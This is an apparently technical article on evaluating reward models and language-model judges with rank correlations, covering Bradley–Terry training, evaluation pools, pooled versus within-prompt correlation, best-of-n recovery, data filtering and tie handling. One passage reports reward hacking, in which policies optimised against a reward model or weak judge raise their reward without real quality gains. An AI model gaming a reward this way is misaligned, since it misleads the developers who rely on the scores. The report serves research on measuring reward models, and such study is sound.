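# Evaluating Reward Models with Rank Correlation: How the Mix of Easy and Hard Comparisons Changes the Result

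## Reward models, evaluation pools and rankings

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human raters, who work too slowly and cost too much to read everything a model writes during training. The scores shape the finished language model, so developers need to know how far to trust them. The usual check is to rank a set of responses by their scores, rank the same responses by a trusted standard, and measure how well the two rankings agree. The result may be the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, or a rank correlation coefficient such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. This number is higher when the reward model is better, but also when the responses are easier to rank.

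### Training on pairs

Most reward models are trained on many thousands of choices between responses. For each choice, a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, collected these choices for summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, collected more comparisons from each labeller by asking for a ranking of four to nine responses at a time. Every pair within a ranking served as a comparison, so ranking nine responses produced 36 comparisons.

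Those 36 pairs overlap heavily. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Any test that draws many pairs from few prompts has the same overlap, so its pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

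To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Training then has to connect these numbers to the labellers' choices. The standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that response *i* beats response *j* depend on the difference between their scores:

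$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimising the negative logarithm of the predicted probability. For a pair whose scores differ by two points, this quantity is 0.13 if the order is right and 2.13 if it is wrong.

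The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the training loss. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise notes that the difference between two rewards predicts a preference, while a single reward has no probabilistic meaning.

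The Bradley–Terry model also allows for disagreement between labellers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in quality by a noise scale before applying the logistic function, so a larger noise scale makes a given difference affect the label less. Even without it, labels for two responses of nearly equal quality are close to coin tosses. Real labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation experiment, its reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labellers who had supplied their training data, and 70% accurate for a held-out group.

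### What the scores are for

A reward model can improve responses without changing the language model that writes them. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, called the policy in this setting. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process repeats over thousands of batches or more. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts from its starting point.

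Some developers use a judge for the same purpose. A judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. In rubric-based training, for instance, the judge checks a response against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as met. Reward models and judges perform similarly. On the leaderboard in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a trained reward model came first and judges took three of the next four places. Evaluators test both in much the same way.

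However a score is produced, it is the response's true quality plus an error, so selecting for high scores favours responses with positive errors as well as good responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves of equal width. In that case, only half of a high-scoring response's apparent advantage is real.

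In that case harder selection still helps, but less than the scores suggest. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it can move the policy towards kinds of response that no labeller compared, so nothing ensures that their scores reflect quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that a policy optimised hard against one of its reward models wrote summaries like "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes this as reward hacking, in which optimisation drives the policy towards responses with high predicted reward but no correspondingly high true value. Rubrics have not removed the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026)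 trained policies on rewards from a weak judge, and the reward rose while the ratings of three stronger judges levelled off.

### Gold labels and the evaluation pool

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the policy's outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out that training is expensive and that a bad policy does not show whether the reward model or the optimisation went wrong. The common alternative is a fixed evaluation pool, a set of prompts, responses and comparisons for testing reward models without training a policy. Each comparison needs a gold label, which is the trusted rating, preference or correctness check that the reward model's scores have to match.

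For questions of taste, gold labels come from people. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses human votes between two responses and excludes ties. Where a right answer exists, a check can replace the vote. Malik and colleagues used small programs to test whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and for factual questions they accepted a label only when two language models had reached it independently. Other researchers replaced people with a larger model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply training labels for smaller ones, and Aouad and colleagues did the same with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

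Some "gold" scores are less reliable than the name suggests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes its gold scores from a stronger judge of a different model family and warns that this judge "is not ground truth". Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges as a reference, and these matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other. That is a good level of agreement, but it still leaves plenty of disagreement.

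Errors in the gold labels also lower the measured agreement of a good reward model. The larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with single labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries. The same model agreed with the combined verdict of several labellers, which is a less noisy gold label, 80% of the time, with a standard error of about six points.

### Comparing orders instead of scores

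Even with gold labels, reward model scores can't be compared directly because each model has its own scale. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a request for "the greatest thing ever". One small model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 and its lowest-ranked tokens below −9.5. Another model's scores may fall in a very different range, so the researchers sorted each model's tokens by score and compared the rankings. *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models, also found that the magnitudes and distributions of scores differed between models. Few of the models it tested had bell-shaped distributions, and none of those distributions were centred on zero.

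The training method explains part of this, since the Bradley–Terry formula does not fix a zero point. Researchers who need comparable scores have to choose one. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy's responses averaged 0. Such a shift does not correct a scale that is stretched in one range and compressed in another. Sorting the responses by score removes this distortion, because any two reward models that put the responses in the same order produce the same ranking, whatever the scores were.

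Rankings also lose information, because they don't record how far apart the scores are. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which only needs the top-scoring response, but it matters for reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order.

### One prompt, five responses

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue and has five responses. Four are sound explanations of similar quality, and the fifth is plainly bad, perhaps just the question copied back. The five responses form ten pairs. Six compare two sound explanations, so the quality gap, meaning the difference in gold quality between the two responses, is small. These are hard pairs, which many scorers get wrong. The other four compare the copied question with a sound explanation. These are easy pairs, which most competent scorers order correctly.

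A scorer that can only identify the bad response ranks it last and orders the other four at random. It gets all four easy pairs right and, on average, three of the six hard ones. Its average accuracy is therefore 70%, even though its scores contain no information about which of the other four explanations is better.

The scorer's 70% is close to the 72% that InstructGPT's reward models reached on human preferences, but it depends on the pool composition, the shares of different kinds of comparison in the pool, above all easy and hard ones. Without the copied question, the same scorer drops to 50%, the level of a coin toss. With the copied question and a second bad response of the same kind, it reaches about 77%, because eight of the fifteen pairs are now easy.

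If this scorer were used for best-of-n selection on the five responses, it would always avoid the copied question and pick one of the four explanations at random. This is useful if the policy often produces broken responses, but close to no selection if it almost never does. The 70% figure doesn't show which case applies.

Real reward models show the pattern as well. *RewardBench* divides its pairs into sections. One of them, Chat, tests whether a reward model can recognise a thorough and correct response. Another, Chat Hard, uses responses with similar ratings and adds examples built to fool judges. Three of the reward models in its 2024 results have exactly the same score on Chat and very different scores on Chat Hard, where guessing gives 50%:

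| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 96.9% | 58.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% |

An evaluator with only the Chat section would have rated the three models equal. Scores fall from one column to the next partly because the quality gaps are smaller and partly because the examples built to fool judges also test something different. Still, no one could have predicted the right-hand column from the left-hand one.

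Anyone who builds an evaluation pool chooses how much its responses differ in quality. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) starts from prompts with sixteen grading criteria each, generates responses with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and keeps six responses per prompt that satisfy different numbers of criteria. It then measures the share of ordered pairs that a scoring method ranks correctly. For the same judges and prompts, the shares would probably have been lower if the six responses had satisfied similar numbers of criteria.

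Malik and colleagues set out to make a harder pool than the original benchmark, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Some of the drop may come from a change of format, because most of the new benchmark requires the model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

A reported agreement of 70%, or 97%, therefore depends on both the reward model and the evaluation pool, and the figure alone does not show how much each contributes.

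## Deciding what is to be ranked

Before choosing responses or a coefficient, an evaluator has to know what decision the scores will support. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning depend on the order of several responses to one prompt. A developer who filters training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a large collection ranks responses to different prompts against one another. A leaderboard ranks policies, usually by their average score over many prompts. A developer choosing a reward model needs a ranking of reward models.

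A reward model can do well on one of these rankings and badly on another. If it will only choose between responses to the same prompt, the within-prompt correlation is the right one to report. Reporting a pooled correlation, computed over the responses to many prompts at once, is an easy mistake in this case.

Researchers who evaluate automatic metrics for machine translation have faced this choice for years. *Ties Matter* (2023) lists three ways to correlate a metric's scores with human ratings: over all translations at once, separately for each source text, or separately for each translation system. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), correlations with human ratings dropped when the researchers compared only translations of the same source. They suggest this may be because most metrics learn to predict the quality of one translation at a time.

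### Adding a constant to one prompt's scores

Suppose a reward model gives the score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ to prompt $x$. Now add an offset $c(x)$, which can differ between prompts but is the same for every response to one prompt. The difference between two responses to that prompt stays the same:

$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The offset therefore doesn't change the order of responses within any prompt, the pairwise accuracy on same-prompt pairs, or the response that best-of-n selection picks. It also leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, for the same reason. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the proof for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses. The offset multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction in the formula by the same number, which cancels.

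Offsets do not change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train policies directly on preferences, proves that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an offset per prompt, given the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

A pooled correlation, however, depends on the offsets. For example, if a reward model's scores match the gold labels exactly on two prompts, A and B, with two responses each, adding 10 to both scores for prompt A can change the correlation.

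| Response | Gold label | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| A2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rho over the four responses falls from 1 to −0.6. The reward model still scores A2 above A1 and B2 above B1, so its best-of-two choices don't change.

The opposite error is also possible. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a translation metric, built as a control, that uses only the source text. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can't be used to distinguish good translations from bad ones. Its scores can still correlate with quality across translations of different texts, because some texts are harder to translate than others.

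### Splitting the pooled correlation

A short derivation shows how much each kind of agreement adds to a pooled correlation. Let $S_{x,i}$ be the score of response $i$ to prompt $x$, and let $O_{x,i}$ be its gold label. Write each as the average for its prompt plus a remainder:

$$S_{x,i}=\mu^S_x+\varepsilon^S_{x,i},\qquad O_{x,i}=\mu^O_x+\varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The covariance of $S$ and $O$ is the average product of their deviations from the overall means $\bar S$ and $\bar O$:

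$$(\mu^S_x-\bar S+\varepsilon^S_{x,i})\,(\mu^O_x-\bar O+\varepsilon^O_{x,i})$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them multiply a prompt average by a remainder. Within one prompt the average is a fixed number and the remainders sum to zero, so these two terms disappear. The other two remain:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O)=\mathrm{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O)+\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O)$$

The first part measures agreement about which prompts have better responses on average. The second measures agreement about which responses are better than others to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation:

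$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b_S\,b_O}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b_S$ and $b_O$ are the shares of variance in the scores and in the gold labels, respectively, that lie between prompts. If both shares are large, the within-prompt correlation has little weight. The same split holds for a pooled Spearman's rho if we replace the scores and labels with their ranks in the whole pool.

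The imbalance can be far greater for Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. A pool of 5,000 prompts with four responses each contains about 200 million pairs, and only 30,000 of them compare responses to the same prompt. A pooled tau would hardly change if the reward model got all 30,000 wrong.

### Choosing the best of four responses

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on a pool of this size. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. Two of the four responses to each prompt came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each response from 0 to 100. For gold labels, Landesberg used the quality scores supplied with the dataset, unchanged, and describes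 them as proxies for true quality.

Landesberg scored the judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that they achieve. Suppose four responses have gold quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice gives about 0.74 on average and perfect choice gives 0.90, so a judge whose picks average 0.82 has a recovery of about 50%.

The judge's pooled correlation with the gold labels was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Its within-prompt correlation was 0.27, and its recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from random choice.

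The gap arises because differences between prompts made up most of the variance, 74% in the judge's scores and 81% in the gold labels. The formula above therefore gives the within-prompt correlation a weight of 0.22, so it contributes only about 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. If the judge had the same prompt averages but could not tell apart responses to the same prompt, its pooled correlation would still be about 0.41. A perfect within-prompt correlation would raise that to only 0.63.

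Landesberg also shows that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the variance lies within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is a better guide. If scores and quality follow bell curves within each prompt and no scores tie, a response's expected quality is its score times the within-prompt correlation, with both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. Recovery then equals the within-prompt correlation, so the judge should have reached 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to tied scores and partly to departures from the bell curve.

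Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem. When Landesberg fitted increasing curves that mapped judges' scores onto the gold labels, the pooled Pearson correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. An increasing curve can bring scores closer to the labels, but it can't put a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one, so a rank correlation would hardly have changed either.

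Five other judges, tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts, all had a higher pooled than within-prompt correlation:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

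Newer models have since replaced these judges, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. The pattern also supports pooled correlation more than the main result does. Sorting the five judges by pooled correlation gives the same order as sorting them by recovery, while sorting by within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to establish which correlation is better for choosing between judges. But pooled correlation can apparently identify the better judge even when it poorly predicts how much that judge will help.

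The size of the gap depends on the pool of responses. Landesberg's four responses came from similar models, so the differences within each prompt are small. Adding a deliberately bad response raises all the figures. The gap was smaller on a set of 512 mathematics prompts, each with 32 responses and gold labels of correct or incorrect. In that set, 70% of the variance in the gold labels lay within prompts. The pooled correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

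In most real uses of best-of-n, all the candidates come from one policy. Landesberg tested this case on only 24 prompts and found a pooled correlation of 0.70 with a recovery of 2.2%. That sample is too small to give a reliable recovery figure, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to go away.

### Filtering data across prompts

Agreement about prompt averages is valuable for filtering data, though useless for best-of-n. A developer who keeps the best 30% of a large pool should take more responses from prompts with several good ones than from prompts with none, so scores must be comparable between prompts.

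Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *WildReward* that scores comparable across prompts also let a developer reject bad responses with a single threshold and help to stabilise reinforcement learning. An offset shared by all of a prompt's scores leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can add noise to the updates unless the training method subtracts each prompt's average score.

To get comparable scores, Peng and colleagues trained a reward model to predict user satisfaction on a four-level scale, rather than training it on pairs. They inferred how satisfied users were from their next messages in conversations with chatbots. They then tested the model on 948 responses pooled across prompts, each labelled positive or negative. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive response scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They found that their model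 did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. The model had some advantage in this test, because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels.

Pairwise training could also determine the offsets if some pairs compared responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such pairs. It also shows that, when quality follows a bell curve for each prompt, responses to different prompts differ more on average than responses to the same prompt. The larger gaps make labelling more reliable, and they would also make cross-prompt comparisons easier in an evaluation pool.

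*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measures the filtering decision itself by keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of responses and averaging their gold ratings. It uses this measure to compare small reward models trained on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4.

The prediction error for a group of responses to one prompt splits in much the same way as the covariance. One part is the error in the differences between responses, and the other is the error in their average. The researchers trained one version on both parts, one with the correct averages shuffled between prompts, and one without the average part. The versions shared the same base model, data, number of updates and random seeds. On 1,123 new prompts, the models with 1.7 billion parameters gave these results, averaged over five seeds:

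| Training target for the prompt's average | Within-prompt accuracy | Mean rating of the kept 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled average | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No average | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version trained without averages had the best within-prompt accuracy but kept the worst set of responses. Random selection would have given a mean rating of 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808, so the version with correct averages captured 52% of the possible gain, and the version without averages captured 39%. In models with 0.6 billion parameters, the version without averages again had the highest accuracy but kept a worse set than the version with correct averages.

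The differences in accuracy are under two points, so they are weak evidence that leaving out the averages improves local ranking. But they show that an evaluator who looked only at within-prompt accuracy would have missed the difference in filtering. A comparison with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, in another set of 1.7-billion-parameter models, makes this clearer. When filtering, the version with correct averages kept a set rated 0.180 points higher than the Bradley–Terry version did. In best-of-four selection, the difference was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

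### Removing the offsets from finished reward models

These training runs slightly changed local ranking as well as the prompt averages. To separate the two effects, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models and changed only their offsets. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they had two small language models generate twelve extra responses, then subtracted the average score of these twelve from the score of each of the prompt's four original responses. This step, called centring, does not change the order of responses within a prompt.

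Centring lowered the mean helpfulness of the kept 30% for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Before centring, the kept sets had mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. For the reward model with the largest loss, centring replaced half of the kept responses. The removed responses had a mean rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, so the mean of the whole kept set fell by half that difference, or 0.33.

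After centring, the kept sets contained fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and more from the third with the worst. The original offsets therefore held information about quality, even though pairwise training does not require them to. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected less helpful sets after centring. For all six reward models, centring lowered the share of kept responses that followed checkable instructions. On news summaries, five of the six selected worse summaries after centring, and one showed almost no change.

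How useful the offsets are depends on the gold labels. In the HelpSteer ratings, about 26% of the variance lay between prompts. Centring scores on the other responses to the same prompt lowered the pooled Spearman correlation for all seven reward models, from between 0.39 and 0.54 to between 0.31 and 0.40. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset whose ratings show almost no differences between prompts, centring raised the pooled correlation for five of the seven, but it did not raise the mean rating of the kept 30% for any of them.

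The effect of better filtering on the final policy is less clear. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained one policy on data filtered by the original scores and another on data filtered by the centred scores. Neither policy was detectably better than the other. Each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model it started from, so the training had too little visible effect for a comparison of the two filters.

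### Ranking policies

A leaderboard averages scores over many prompts, so random errors on single responses largely cancel. The offsets also cancel if every policy answers the same prompts, because they shift every policy's average by the same amount. A bias towards one policy's style remains no matter how many prompts there are. Landesberg accepts aggregate measures for leaderboards and names this kind of bias as the main risk.

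Offsets become a problem when policies answer different prompts, and giving every policy the same prompts avoids this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five policies different subsets of prompts in twenty arrangements. Depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from its ranking on all the prompts in zero to twelve of the arrangements. Centring made little difference to agreement with a large judge's ranking. Five policies form only ten pairs, so swapping one pair changes Kendall's tau by 0.2, which makes small effects hard to detect.

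The evaluator can then rank the policies by average score and by average gold label, and compare the two rankings. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses this comparison as one of its measures. A plain rank correlation penalizes a swap between two nearly equal policies as much as a swap between two very different ones. Soft pairwise accuracy reduces this effect by comparing how confidently the evaluator can rank each pair from the scores and from the human ratings. It was an official measure for ranking translation systems at the annual WMT contest in 2024 and 2025, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026).

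### Ranking reward models

When the ranked items are reward models, the correlation tests a benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ranks 20 reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the response each model picks as the best of 16 for every prompt, then compares the two rankings with Spearman's rho. In a similar test of 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-n results.

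Both studies chose reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, so easy comparisons between very weak and very strong models help raise the correlation. A developer usually has to choose between a few strong reward models, and the overall correlation of 0.87 does not show how well the benchmark ranks those.

The choice of measure may also make little difference to which reward model wins. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected one of nine scorers using half of their prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Selecting by the quality of the kept data instead of by within-prompt accuracy gained 0.04 rating points on average. In one of the two rounds, both rules picked the same reward model. The gain disappeared when they left out prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

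### Matching the measure to the decision

The table pairs each decision with a measure that fits it, and notes whether a prompt offset can change the outcome.

| Decision | What to rank | Suitable measure | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of n responses | Responses to one prompt | Within-prompt correlation and recovery | None |
| Train a policy by reinforcement learning | Responses to one prompt, sampled from that policy | Within-prompt correlation or pairwise accuracy | None on the optimal policy, but may make training less stable |
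| Filter training data | Responses across prompts | Mean gold rating of the kept set, with pooled correlation as a supplement | Can change which responses are kept |
| Build a leaderboard | Policies | Rank correlation or soft pairwise accuracy on policy averages | None if all policies answer the same prompts |
| Choose a reward model | Reward models | The measure for the intended use, compared among the serious candidates | Depends on the intended use |

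## Computing Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

For a single prompt, both coefficients compare two rankings of the same $n$ responses, one by gold label and one by the reward model's score. Rank 1 is the best response in both rankings. Kendall's coefficient depends on how many pairs of responses the two rankings put in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient depends on how far each response's rank differs between the two rankings.

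### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

The responses form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If neither ranking has ties, each pair is either concordant, meaning that both rankings put the same response first, or discordant. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau are:

$$A=\frac{C}{C+D},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The discordant share is $1-A$, so

$$\tau=A-(1-A)=2A-1$$

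Tau therefore gives the same information as accuracy, but on a scale where guessing scores 0 instead of 50%. The 70% accuracy of the scorer that could only spot the copied question corresponds to a tau of 0.40, and the 96.9% that three reward models reached on the Chat section of *RewardBench* corresponds to a tau of 0.94.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Without ties, both sets of ranks run from 1 to $n$, so they have the same variance, $(n^2-1)/12$. Let $d_i$ be the difference between a response's two ranks. The average of $d_i^2$ is twice the variance minus twice the covariance, and rearranging gives the textbook formula:

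$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose six responses have gold ranks 1 to 6, and two scorers rank them as follows.

| Gold rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer X | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Scorer Y | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Scorer X swaps three pairs of neighbours. Scorer Y ranks three responses above the best one but orders all other pairs correctly. Each scorer gets three of the 15 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 0.80 and a tau of 0.60.

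Their rhos differ. X moves every response by one place, so its squared differences add up to 6 and its rho is $1-36/210=0.83$. Y moves one response by three places and three others by one, so its squared differences add up to $9+1+1+1=12$ and its rho is 0.66.

The gap has a simple explanation in terms of pairs. Let $R_i$ be the scorer's rank for the response with gold rank $i$. This is one plus the number of responses that the scorer puts ahead of it. In the sum $\sum iR_i$, a pair with gold ranks $i<j$ therefore contributes $j$ if the scorer orders it correctly and $i$ if not, so each wrong pair lowers the sum by $j-i$. Since $\sum d_i^2=2(\sum i^2-\sum iR_i)$, it follows that

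$$\sum d_i^2=2\sum_{\text{wrong pairs}}(j-i)$$

X's wrong pairs are each one place apart in the gold order, so their distances add up to 3. Y's are one, two and three places apart, which adds up to 6. Every wrong pair lowers tau by the same amount, but lowers rho in proportion to the number of places between the two responses. Responses many places apart are usually easier to tell apart, so mistakes on easy pairs tend to lower rho more than mistakes on hard ones. But the number of places is only a rough guide to the difference in quality, because two neighbours in the gold order may be almost equal or far apart in quality.

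### Comparing figures from different studies

Rho is usually further from zero than tau, so a rho from one study cannot be compared directly with a tau from another. If scores and gold labels follow a joint bell curve with Pearson correlation $r$, then in a large sample $\tau=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$ and $\rho=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$. This gives a rough conversion:

| Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy |
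|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

The same reward model can have a Spearman's rho of 0.68 and a Kendall's tau of 0.49 on the same pool of responses. The conversion between the two coefficients assumes that the data follow a bell curve, so it fails when the pool contains a cluster of very bad responses.

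The choice between Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau matters little when comparing scorers within prompts. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested coefficients on 30 sets of human ratings and 32 automatic metrics. They repeatedly split each dataset in half, ranked the metrics on both halves, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. When correlations were averaged over inputs, agreement was 0.738 for Spearman and 0.739 for Kendall. Pearson was slightly more stable at 0.768, but it assumes that the score scale is meaningful, which is doubtful for reward models.

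A newer coefficient, Chatterjee's xi, also appears in work on reward models, including that of Wen and colleagues. To compute it, list the responses in gold order and add up the jumps between the scorer's ranks for neighbouring responses:

$$\xi=1-\frac{3\sum|R_{i+1}-R_i|}{n^2-1}$$

Xi measures how well one ranking can be predicted from the other, whether the two run in the same or opposite order. A perfectly reversed ranking therefore gets the same value as a perfect one, which for six responses is only 0.57. Y scores higher than X on xi, 0.31 to 0.23. Because xi doesn't show the direction of the relationship, it should be reported with a coefficient whose sign does.

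### Tied scores

Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but judges often do because they score on short scales. In Gao, Hu and colleagues' data, GPT-4 Turbo's tie rate was 45% on a scale from 1 to 5 and 22% on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging ten sampled scores cut these rates to 18% and 2%.

Let $T_s$ be the number of pairs tied only in the scores, $T_g$ the number tied only in the gold labels, $T_{sg}$ the number tied in both, and $P$ the number of all pairs. Three coefficients share the numerator $C-D$ and differ in what they divide it by. They are Kendall's original coefficient, now called tau-a, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, and tau-b:

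$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{P},\qquad \gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D},\qquad \tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_g)(C+D+T_s)}}$$

Without ties, all three are equal. The prompt about the blue sky, with its four sound explanations and a copied question, shows how ties make them differ. Suppose the gold labels rank all five responses, and a judge gives each explanation 8 out of 10 and the copied question 1. The judge gets the four easy pairs right and ties the six hard ones, so $C=4$, $D=0$ and $T_s=6$.

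An evaluator who drops the ties has four pairs left, all correct. Accuracy is 100% and gamma is 1.

Counting each tie as half right gives $4+3=7$ correct pairs out of ten, or 70%. Doubling this accuracy and subtracting 1 gives 0.40, which equals tau-a. This equality holds whenever the gold labels have no ties.

Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that the gold labels order (ten) and the number that the judge orders (four), which gives $4/\sqrt{10\times4}=0.63$.

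Now suppose the judge breaks its ties at random. This adds no information, so a fair measure should give the same value on average.

| Measure | Judge with ties | Same judge, ties broken at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ties dropped | 100% | 70% |
| Gamma | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy, ties half right | 70% | 70% |
| Tau-a | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tau-b | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.71 | 0.50 |

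Only half credit and tau-a pass. They also match best-of-n selection, where a tie for first place must be broken and an arbitrary choice is right about half the time. Dropping ties is the worst option because a judge can improve its result by scoring hard pairs as ties. Tau-b and rho reward this too, though less. Many packages, including Python's SciPy, compute tau-b by default, so a published "Kendall's tau" for a judge is often tau-b.

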